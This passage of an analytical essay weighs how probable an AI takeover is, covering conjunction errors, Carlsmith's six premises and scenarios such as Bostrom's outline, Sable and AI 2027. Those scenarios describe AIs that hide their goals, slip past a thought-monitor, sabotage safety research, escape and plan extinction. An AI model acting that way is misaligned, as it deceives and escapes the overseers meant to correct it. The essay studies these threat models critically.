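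A little arithmetic shows how much confidence this leaves room for. Let *s* be the probability that a superintelligence would stand to humanity as Stockfish stands to an amateur in an even game. Suppose that it would then win 99% of the time, and that otherwise it would win 10% of the time. Its overall chance of winning is

P(win) = 0.99 × s + 0.10 × (1 − s)

If *s* is 60%, the result is about 63%. To reach 90%, someone would have to be about 90% sure that the comparison holds, including the starting position. Stockfish's near-perfect record doesn't justify that confidence, because it is evidence only about chess.

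## How added detail changes a probability

Someone who doesn't trust a direct estimate of who would win can try to build one from smaller parts. They can list the pathways to a takeover and add up their probabilities, or split the event into stages and multiply the probabilities of each. With either method, people's answers depend heavily on how finely they divide the question, and psychologists have measured errors in both directions.

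### The conjunction rule

Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. This law is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The probability that A and B both happen can't exceed the probability that B happens, whether or not the two events are related, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which B happens. So "an AI takes over by releasing an engineered virus" can't be more probable than "an AI takes over", which includes that pathway and every other.

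Every detail that might turn out false makes a story less probable. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky interrupts an imagined forecast about an arms race to ask how the forecaster knows it will be China.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the conjunction rule applies to the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *One Extinction Scenario*, part of the book's online resources, they say the story isn't a prediction, because combining even a few plausible choices makes any one path very unlikely. They still expect the same outcome because they think many paths lead to it. The conjunction rule doesn't refute this, since showing that one scenario is far-fetched removes only that scenario's share of the total probability.

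### Why a detailed story can feel more likely

People often break the conjunction rule without noticing. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who was 31, outspoken and very bright, and who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it.

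Tversky and Kahneman checked whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. They had a new group rate how likely each statement was on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training in statistics helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake. Doctors did worse on a similar test in their own field, with an average of 91% ranking a typical symptom together with an unusual one as more probable than the unusual one alone.

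Tversky and Kahneman think people were judging how well each description fitted Linda, and adding feminism improved the fit. A plausible cause has a similar effect in stories about the future. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the same error when the question was about one man having had a heart attack and a different man being over 55, so that age couldn't explain the heart attack.

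The experiment closest to the debate about AI took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* US-Soviet relations would be suspended, and their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. Similarly, students gave a probability of 3.1% to a California earthquake causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, but only 2.2% to a flood that deadly anywhere in North America.

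Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the longer version leads people towards the easier question of how likely a break in relations is *if* Russia invades Poland. If that probability is 30% but an invasion has only a 1% chance, the probability of both is 0.3%. A reader of a takeover story can make the same mistake by agreeing that an AI in control of a country's weapons would win, but forgetting to multiply by the chance that it would get control of them.

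However, no forecaster in Istanbul saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. Some who read only about the break in relations may never have thought of Poland, and learning of a plausible route to an event is a good reason to raise one's estimate of it. The results show that at least one group was wrong, but not which. Reading a takeover scenario could likewise correct an estimate that was too low.

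Tversky and Kahneman agree that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that something is feasible. They object to using scenarios as the main way to judge probability, because scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan. Failure may be just as probable, but it can happen in many ways that each look unlikely, so no single story makes it seem likely. By this reasoning, stories of takeover make the AI's plans look too reliable, and stories in which humans contain the AI do the same for human plans.

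### Missing branches

People make the opposite error with possibilities that nobody mentions. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this with a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The full diagram had six main branches, such as battery and fuel problems, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

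Some people saw a diagram with three of the six branches missing. They should have moved the share of those branches into "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, set the answers beside the share that would have matched the answers of people who saw the full diagram:

| Who answered, and what was missing | Share given to "all other problems" | Share that would have matched |
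|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, yet they moved less than half of the probability they should have. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. So a reader who can name only two or three pathways to a takeover may underestimate the total probability, even if they remember that there could be others.

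Splitting a branch has an effect too. When Fischhoff and colleagues presented one branch as two separate ones, people thought it accounted for more of the failures. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler later explained such results with *support theory*. On this theory, people judge a description by its support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

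support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Dividing an event into explicit cases usually makes it seem more likely, because each case brings to mind evidence that the general description did not. For example, "a takeover by cyberattack, engineered disease, bribery or some other means" tends to seem more likely than "a takeover", although the two descriptions cover the same events.

A longer list can bring an estimate closer to the truth or push it too high. We can't tell which happened in the car experiment, because nobody compared the answers with records of real breakdowns. In the same way, a list of ways that humans could detect and stop an AI would make human survival seem more likely.

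### Adding up many pathways

An AI would need only one pathway to work. Suppose that there are twenty, that each has a 1% chance of leading to a takeover, and that they are independent of one another. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

Adding the percentages would give 20%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where more than one pathway would have worked. A takeover could therefore be a serious possibility even if every scenario anyone wrote down was very unlikely.

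The pathways probably aren't independent, though. Many of them might require the AI to copy itself secretly onto computers that its developer doesn't control. If it couldn't do that, they would all fail together. The table keeps each pathway's overall chance at 1% but assumes that all twenty depend on one shared condition:

| Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance of each pathway if it holds | Chance that at least one works |
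|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 18% |
| 20% | 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 2% | 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% |

In the last row, twenty pathways make a takeover no more likely than one does. Anyone who adds up pathways therefore also has to say what those pathways have in common.

If an AI has to get past several safeguards, shared causes have the opposite effect, because they raise the chance that all the safeguards fail together. If five safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, the chance that all five fail is one in 100,000. If a single cause with a 1% chance of occurring would disable all five, that chance is at least one in 100. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together.

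The 1% in this example is a guess, and people are often reluctant to go lower. Someone who gives at least 1% to anything that isn't plainly impossible, and treats the possibilities as independent, will put the chance of a takeover at 63% or more after reading a list of a hundred far-fetched pathways.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to estimate the risk from its parts is Carlsmith's, which multiplies six probabilities. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares offered rival figures for the same six premises. Each figure assumes that the premises above it are true, and all the events have to happen by 2070:

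| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building the relevant kind of AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% |
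| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **69%** |

The fifth premise is closest to the question of who would win a contest for control. Carlsmith gives it 40% because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less than the loss of all human power. He thinks humans might still correct the problem at that stage, though he says things would by then be "looking dire".

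His 40% differs somewhat from an estimate of a superintelligence's chance of winning. The 2070 deadline lowers the figure, as does including systems that are not superintelligent. But the figure is also conditional on AI having already done enormous damage, which raises it, because such damage is evidence that the AI is powerful or that people have responded badly.

Carlsmith treats all these numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He later revised his estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the separate premises. If he had changed only the fifth premise, its probability would have had to rise from 40% to about 78%. He told Soares that he was thinking of raising it, because an AI able to do $1 trillion of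 damage might often be able to go further.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of calculation altogether. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance of passing all six. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

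Yudkowsky thinks people usually make three mistakes when they estimate an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They don't revise the probabilities of later stages enough after assuming the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

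A small model shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass each stage 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that he was weak and would pass each stage 40% of the time. Before the contest, his chance of passing any stage, considered on its own, is 50%, as Silver said. But his chance of passing all six is about 11%, because a candidate who passes the first few is probably strong. After four successes, his chance of passing the last two is about 72%, close to the markets' estimate.

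Soares applies the objection to Carlsmith's estimate of 5%. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* stages will arrive at a probability of around 1 in 2^*n*. That is about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between them. Soares worries that the number of stages produced the answer. He thinks that if the early premises turned out to be true, there would probably be an underlying reason that made the later ones likely too.

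Carlsmith had anticipated part of this by trying a version with only three premises. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% in total. His total for six premises was 69%, so the number of stages affected his answer too. That effect is much smaller than the gap between the two men, which comes mainly from their different beliefs.

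Carlsmith mainly replies that some claims really do have several parts. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them deserves a very low probability, and the probabilities of its parts should be multiplied. He thinks a good argument states whatever links the stages as a separate premise. In Silver's case that might be "Trump is a very effective campaigner". For AI, he suggests very fast growth in abilities, or civilisation's general incompetence in responding to danger.

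Soares also points out that the same method can make survival look unlikely. Suppose humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive without all three. That is a good reply, and we should also check whether every stage is necessary in other arguments of this kind, including his own. Carlsmith thinks catastrophes that don't fit his six premises would add only a percentage point or two.

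Others object to the word "fallacy". Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one takes account of the stages before it, so the fault lies in the numbers people choose. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) treats the three mistakes as ways of using the method badly. Jeff Kaufman wrote this reply after Yudkowsky ridiculed a calculation of his. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, said that the best forecasters there broke questions into stages all the time. Silver's forecast is also weak evidence against the method, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

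Comparing the figures premise by premise is more useful than comparing the totals. Soares's total is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and the fifth premise, where his figure is 2.4 times as high, contributes most to that difference. He thinks few AI systems would be able to do $1 trillion of damage but unable to kill everyone. He also expects people to learn little from such a disaster, since the coronavirus pandemic did not lead governments to ban risky experiments on viruses.

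Carlsmith found that example fairly convincing, but he noted that much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power. He thinks an AI that killed 50 million people before humans regained control would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% with Soares's 95% raises Carlsmith's total only from 5% to 12%, so most of their disagreement is about whether the contest would happen.

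### What a failed search for a pathway shows

If people look hard for a convincing pathway and don't find one, they should become less confident that one exists. How much less depends on how likely the search was to find a pathway if there was one. Not finding an elephant in the kitchen is excellent evidence that no elephant is there, but not finding a particular ant is almost no evidence, because an ant is easy to miss.

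Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a workable pathway exists, and let *s* be the probability that the search would find a convincing one if it did. Assume that nobody finds a pathway convincing when none exists. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that a pathway exists after a failed search:

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

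The table shows the result for two people, one of whom starts at 50% and the other at 90%:

| Chance that the search would have succeeded (s) | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 89% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

A poor search hardly changes either estimate, while a nearly exhaustive one lowers both greatly. If the AI's chance of finding and completing a pathway that exists stays the same, the probability of a takeover falls in the same proportion as these estimates.

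People disagree about whether the search for a takeover pathway has failed. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith says that tiny self-copying machines and engineered diseases often seem uniquely frightening, especially when the AI can also hack into anything. Without them, he finds it harder to describe how an AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, including through persuasion, economic success or seizing ordinary weapons. Soares thinks these technologies are easily enough to support the argument. For anyone who doubts that an AI could develop them in time, Carlsmith's difficulty is a partial failure to find a pathway. But Carlsmith adds that the things nobody can think of are plausibly the largest category.

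There are good reasons to think *s* is low. Experts miss ways for a system to fail even when nobody is trying to make it fail. Slovic and colleagues describe the DC-10 airliner, whose designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls, and the Teton Dam, which collapsed in 1976 after its engineers had been certain they had solved its many serious problems. A superintelligence would look for weaknesses deliberately and would be better at finding them than the people who searched first. People who found a convincing way to destroy civilisation might also decide not to publish it.

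But *s* can't be low if workable pathways are common and easy to see. If there were twenty, and people had an independent 10% chance of finding each, they would find at least one about 88% of the time. If someone starts out thinking that zero, one and twenty workable pathways are equally likely, a failed search changes those probabilities to about 49%, 45% and 6%. The failure is strong evidence against there being many easily found pathways, but only weak evidence against a single obscure one.

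Someone can avoid this conclusion by saying that the pathways are beyond human understanding, so no human search could find them. That position is consistent, and it makes *s* close to zero. But anyone who takes it must give up the argument that a takeover is likely because people can already see so many ways for it to happen. Their case would then depend on a direct estimate of who would win, with all the conditions that estimate requires.

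## The takeover scenarios that have been written

Several people have written scenarios describing how an AI could take over. By the conjunction rule, a detailed scenario is very unlikely to happen exactly as written, but it can still be useful. If all its steps are possible, a takeover is possible. Writing a scenario also forces the author to explain how the AI gets from each step to the next, which can expose assumptions that are easy to miss in a general argument. Readers can then ask which steps require superhuman ability and which require only ordinary skill or careless people. Authors often leave the most dangerous steps vague, partly because publishing the details could help someone carry them out.

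The best-known scenarios are an outline in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the story of an AI called Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and *AI 2027*, which a group of forecasters published in April 2025. Each gives the AI a different starting position and depends on a different step.

### Bostrom's outline

Bostrom's outline has four phases. In the first, the AI depends on human programmers to improve it. In the second, it becomes better than they are at designing AI and rapidly improves itself until it is superintelligent. In the third, it pretends to cooperate while secretly making plans and gathering resources. In the fourth, it is strong enough to act openly.

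The AI starts with little more than one project's computers. It makes up for this with what Bostrom calls superpowers, meaning overwhelming skill at strategically important tasks. He lists six: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and producing wealth. An AI that had only the first could use it to gain the others, so the whole outline depends on self-improvement. If that were slow, or if the programmers could see what it was leading to, the AI might never be able to prepare.

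Bostrom relies most on intelligence in the secret phase, when the AI has to turn persuasion and hacking into physical power. He assumes that new technology would let it do this from a small start. This assumption is open to titotal's doubts that an AI could invent technology without long series of experiments. Bostrom's outline also works only if one AI is far ahead of all others. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any country's lead in AI short-lived, and stolen AI could give the leading system rivals.

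Bostrom offers the outline as an illustration and expects a real superintelligence to find a better plan than any human could. He thinks it would not choose a plan that people today can tell would fail. This makes the outline hard to criticise, because a defender can answer any objection to a step by saying that the AI would have done something else.

### Sable

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, retells the Sable story in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. A company has a new technique that makes its AI, Sable, much more intelligent when it runs on more processors. As a test, the company runs Sable on all its processors at once and gives it hard mathematics problems. A smaller AI watches for forbidden thoughts, but Sable starts to think in terms that the monitor doesn't recognise. Sable then finds a way to pass its new aims on to the weaker version the company sells to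 the public.

Some copies of that version escape, steal money, rent computers, recruit human helpers and sabotage rival AI companies. Later, Sable causes an epidemic that leaves people dependent on AI for treatments and for keeping the economy going, so they give Sable enormous computing power. It uses this to become fully superintelligent, and humanity dies out once Sable no longer needs people.

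Sable delays the last steps because if it killed everyone early on, nobody would maintain its data centres. It also puts off improving itself because it isn't sure that a more intelligent successor would share its goals. An AI that is not yet fully superintelligent therefore carries out most of the takeover. Human criminals already steal money and recruit helpers, but no criminal organisation has ever secretly held back a whole industry, so that part of the story seems to require superhuman ability.

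Alexander's main objection is to the new technique, which he calls a "deus ex machina". He considers it an extra assumption that Yudkowsky and Soares never justify, though not an especially implausible one. It makes a single AI suddenly go from safe to dangerous, whereas many competing AI systems might otherwise improve gradually over years. Alexander says that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a jump is likely, this is their real disagreement with more moderate people and they should defend it. He also finds the hacking and the epidemic unnecessary, because he expects people to put AI in charge of the economy without being tricked into it.

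In the online resources for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a longer book would have explored several scenarios. Where they could, they included alternatives within the story to show that each of them ends badly. For example, Sable can become independent of people through robot factories or through new technology, whichever comes first. This is a good answer to doubts about one of the later steps. But the alternatives all come after the jump in intelligence, so without it they would all fail, like the twenty pathways that shared one condition.

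### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI advances without a sudden jump. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record. In the scenario, an invented American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026, its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI help. Each new model speeds up the research further.

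In an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland summarises the rest. In early 2027 China steals OpenBrain's model and is then only a few months behind the company. Over that year OpenBrain's AI goes from nearly automating programming to surpassing the best humans at every cognitive task, and gradually develops goals of its own. The company notices signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and an employee leaks the evidence to the press. A committee of officials and company leaders then votes on whether to slow down.

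In one ending the race continues. By then the AI does all the research, so it can build successors that share its goals. Companies and governments use these systems everywhere because the systems are so capable and because any country that refused would fall behind. From 2028, robots build factories and more robots. The United States and China agree to hand over control to a new AI that is supposed to serve both, but both of the AI systems that shape it are misaligned. By 2030 AI runs nearly everything, and it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

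In the other ending, the committee slows development for a few months, and OpenBrain switches to a safer kind of AI that turns out to be aligned. The forecasters consider the race ending more likely. Lifland says they tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than a few months, but couldn't find realistic political assumptions that allowed it. The hopeful ending therefore assumes that the technical problem is easy enough to solve within a few months.

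In the race ending, the most important step is that people go on trusting an AI that is secretly shaping its successors. Lifland thinks humanity's fate is settled once everyone relies on misaligned AI to run everything, and that the weapon is only one way it could end. The AI needs superhuman ability to do the research and to hide its goals from experts who are looking for them. Other steps don't require superhuman ability: Chinese spies steal the model, a committee chooses to race, and governments hand over power.

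The forecasters also assume that intelligence can speed up physical work enormously. Their robot economy takes about two years to build, far less time than it took to develop and produce a single type of fighter aircraft. They are unsure even about the pace of software progress. In their scenario, AI takes a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone, but they say this could plausibly take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

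AI 2027 claims more for its story than Bostrom or Yudkowsky and Soares do for theirs. It presents the story as its writers' best guess and says it aims for accurate prediction, though it also compares the task to predicting how a third world war would go. Lifland, one of the writers, says they tried to choose the most likely option on the biggest questions and then added details they knew were improbable. He thinks the exact goals they gave the AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

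Choosing the most likely event at every point would have made the story less realistic. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance each month, the best guess for any one month is that it won't happen. But over three years, it has about a 67% chance of happening at least once. A realistic story therefore has to contain some unlikely events, although a reader can fairly call each of them far-fetched.

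The forecasters have since moved their dates both earlier and later, which changes when a contest for control might begin but not who would win it. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI as capable as humans, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

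| | Bostrom's outline | Sable | *AI 2027*, race ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI starts with | One project's computers | One company's computers, for a single test | A leading company's trust and its research |
| Step that carries the weight | Rapid self-improvement | A sudden jump in intelligence | Building successors while people trust it |
| What the authors assume intelligence can do | Turn a small start into physical power | Stay hidden while crippling rivals | Build a robot economy in about two years |
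| What the authors claim for it | An illustration | One of many possible paths | A best guess with improbable details |

### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). For the sake of argument he accepts most of the story up to the last steps, but he objects that it underrates defence. If AI can cover the world in factories by 2030, he argues, the world's second-strongest AI should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors that detect disease. People could also have loyal AI on their own devices to help them resist manipulation. He thinks a biological attack would then be very unlikely to kill nearly everyone at once, though he expects such a war would still be extremely dangerous.

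Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, partly agrees. He thinks real events would be messier than the story and that slower progress would leave more room for defence. But he points out that in the race ending, nobody works out how to make AI loyal to anyone. The second-strongest AI is misaligned too, and the AIs people would ask to build their defences are the ones planning to take over.

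In the comments, the researcher Tom Davidson replied that an AI would risk exposing itself if it deliberately did bad work on defence. He suggested that OpenBrain could ask the AI for the fifty most promising ideas and ask human experts for fifty of their own. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence that it was holding back. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could fund many impressive defence projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it. He added that a few employees might become suspicious, but they couldn't persuade everyone else. When another commenter suggested that the whole company might want strong defences, Kokotajlo accepted that this would be a different situation, because he had imagined leaders who trusted the AI.

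They also disagree about how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo fears that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose. Davidson thinks six months would matter little, since installing equipment across the world takes years. If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of research at the old speed, but only six months of construction. The lead therefore matters more in fields such as hacking than in fitting air filters.

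In the same discussion, Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that people build defences in time. He wrote that chatbots had already contributed to delusions in some users, and that nobody had built an AI beforehand to talk those users out of them. This is a reason to doubt that defences will appear automatically, but not a reason to doubt that they would work if people built them.

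Buterin's argument is stronger against extinction than against takeover. Filters and sensors would do little to stop governments from handing power to AI. They could help afterwards, because people an AI can't easily kill still have some ability to bargain or revolt. Trustworthy personal AI might prevent the handover, but it would have to exist before the misaligned systems were in charge.

Kokotajlo says that once a company and its government trust misaligned superintelligences, the AIs "are the superior player AND they have the better hand of cards". In *AI 2027*, people have already given the AI resources by the time it acts openly, so the scenario is weak evidence that intelligence can overcome a large disadvantage in resources.

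### RAND's study of extinction

A team at RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, started from the ways humanity could die out and asked whether an AI could bring them about. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They assumed that the AI would try to cause extinction, and examined only whether it could succeed using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate.

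They found no plausible way to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. To cause extinction this way, an AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The team could not say whether this was likely but could not rule it out.

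Ordinary global warming would not be enough either, but mass production of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The RAND team called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" in its report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), but was unsure what part AI would play. The team also noted that an attacker might combine several methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone.

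The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control over the physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks people could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. He still opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

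In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objects that an AI could take control without killing nearly as many people. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any method and at any speed. The Observatory also sees no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods researchers had thought of.

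A reader replied that RAND had deliberately studied only extinction, and that critics should name another method if they think there is one. The point about scope is fair, but it means we can't use the study to judge how likely a takeover is. An AI that ruled people could keep them working in its power stations, so it might not need the fourth item on RAND's list. The Dutch example also has a weakness. The bombers belonged to an army that had already invaded, and the occupation ended after five years with help from other countries. A takeover would have to be permanent, and nobody would be left outside it to help.

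### Stories in which humanity survives

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive rather than how AI could take over. Humanity survives if either of the two premises in their argument for doom is false, and they describe two ways for each to fail. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research needed to get there. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would.

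This approach treats the probability of doom as the probability that all four survival stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the result is about 6%. With a 90% chance for each, it is about 66%. Readers who see only takeover stories can easily overlook the ways humanity might survive. But the approach has the same weakness as Carlsmith's, because adding more ways to survive lowers the result. A single cause, such as a race between countries, could also make several of the survival stories fail together.

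If premises 1 and 2 of the argument for takeover are true, neither a research ban nor good goals can prevent a takeover, at least by the AI in question. Detection still could, but it would have to keep working, because even a small chance of failure each year adds up over a century. Part of the story about scientific obstacles also remains possible, since slow experiments, scarce hardware or well-armed opponents could keep a superintelligent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. In that case the scaling premise would be false in the form the argument needs.

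### What tabletop exercises can show

A scenario's author decides what everyone does, including the people trying to stop the AI. In a tabletop exercise, other people make those decisions. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises and on comments from more than 100 people.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between 2020 and 2024. In each game, four teams represent two countries and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and AI research to fund without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator works out the results. Each team can take only two policy actions per turn, so players can't deal with every problem at once.

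The lessons come from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. They often saw races between teams make the world less stable. Players reached international agreements, but these were not always robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific exercise, which RAND ran four times. Participants played senior American officials advising the president during a huge cyberattack. At first nobody knew who was responsible. About a week later in the game, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

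Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or AI. Many thought the government lacked the means to respond to such an attack, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if AI agents were behind it. They wanted experts who could analyse a dangerous AI quickly, infrastructure that could withstand an attack, and a plan written in advance.

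These exercises are useful evidence about human defenders. An AI that could make an attack look like another country's work might gain time, and could do so without being more intelligent than the officials. But the exercises can't show how likely the AI would be to win. RAND's designers decided how far the agents had spread before anyone could respond, and the designers of Intelligence Rising decided in advance which technologies players could discover and what each would require. No player can make a move that only a superintelligence would think of. Intelligence Rising is also mainly a teaching game, intended partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks, so frequent disasters in it would not be independent evidence that such disasters are likely.

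### Different stories and different policies

Collier argues in *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that it matters which takeover scenario is most realistic, because different scenarios support different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier thinks this proposal depends on specific beliefs, including that the danger will come from a single AI that other systems can't monitor or counter. If AI instead improves more steadily, researchers can learn from weaker systems and will have more than one chance to get safety right.

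Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a rapid rise to superintelligence. Collier disagrees, and finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain without one. *AI 2027* partly supports both. Humanity gets months of warning in the story and can still lose, so a takeover doesn't require an AI that becomes dangerous overnight. But humanity survives the same events if the committee votes the other way and the technical problem turns out to be manageable. Without a sudden jump, the outcome depends much more on what people decide.

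Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to Kokotajlo's team on policy than Collier's argument might suggest. In 2026 Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario showing what they think should happen. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of safety work. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world was on course for a "really scary status quo". Both groups want an international agreement to restrain AI, although Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop its progress for decades and Kokotajlo's team wants to slow it down.

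The scenarios differ more about what is worth doing before such an agreement exists. In *AI 2027*, the company catches its AI sabotaging research while there is still time to act, so better monitoring and protection for employees who speak out could change the ending. In the Sable story, the company is already monitoring its AI and notices nothing.

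## Whether the claim can be tested, and who must prove what

If a real takeover went as unnoticed as Sable's, people might see no evidence for or against the danger until it was too late to act. Some critics conclude that the claim is unfalsifiable, meaning no observation could prove it false.

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make this criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an actual superintelligence, but they ask for a theory that also predicts something about earlier AI systems, so that people can check it. Without such predictions, they say, the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee today's language models, or how easy it would be to make them friendly, yet said afterwards that their theory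 had always allowed for both.

Most of the essay concerns what AI systems want. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model's friendliness is weak evidence of its real goals, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that by this reasoning, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone.

Premise 2 sets that dispute aside, but a similar charge applies to premise 4, the claim that the far more intelligent side usually wins. A defender could say that an AI that tried and failed to seize power wasn't intelligent enough, or that a superintelligence would find a workable plan even if nobody else could. If defenders always give these answers, no result could count against the claim.

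Probability theory offers a check on this. Let H be a claim and E a possible observation. A consistent person's probabilities have to satisfy

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

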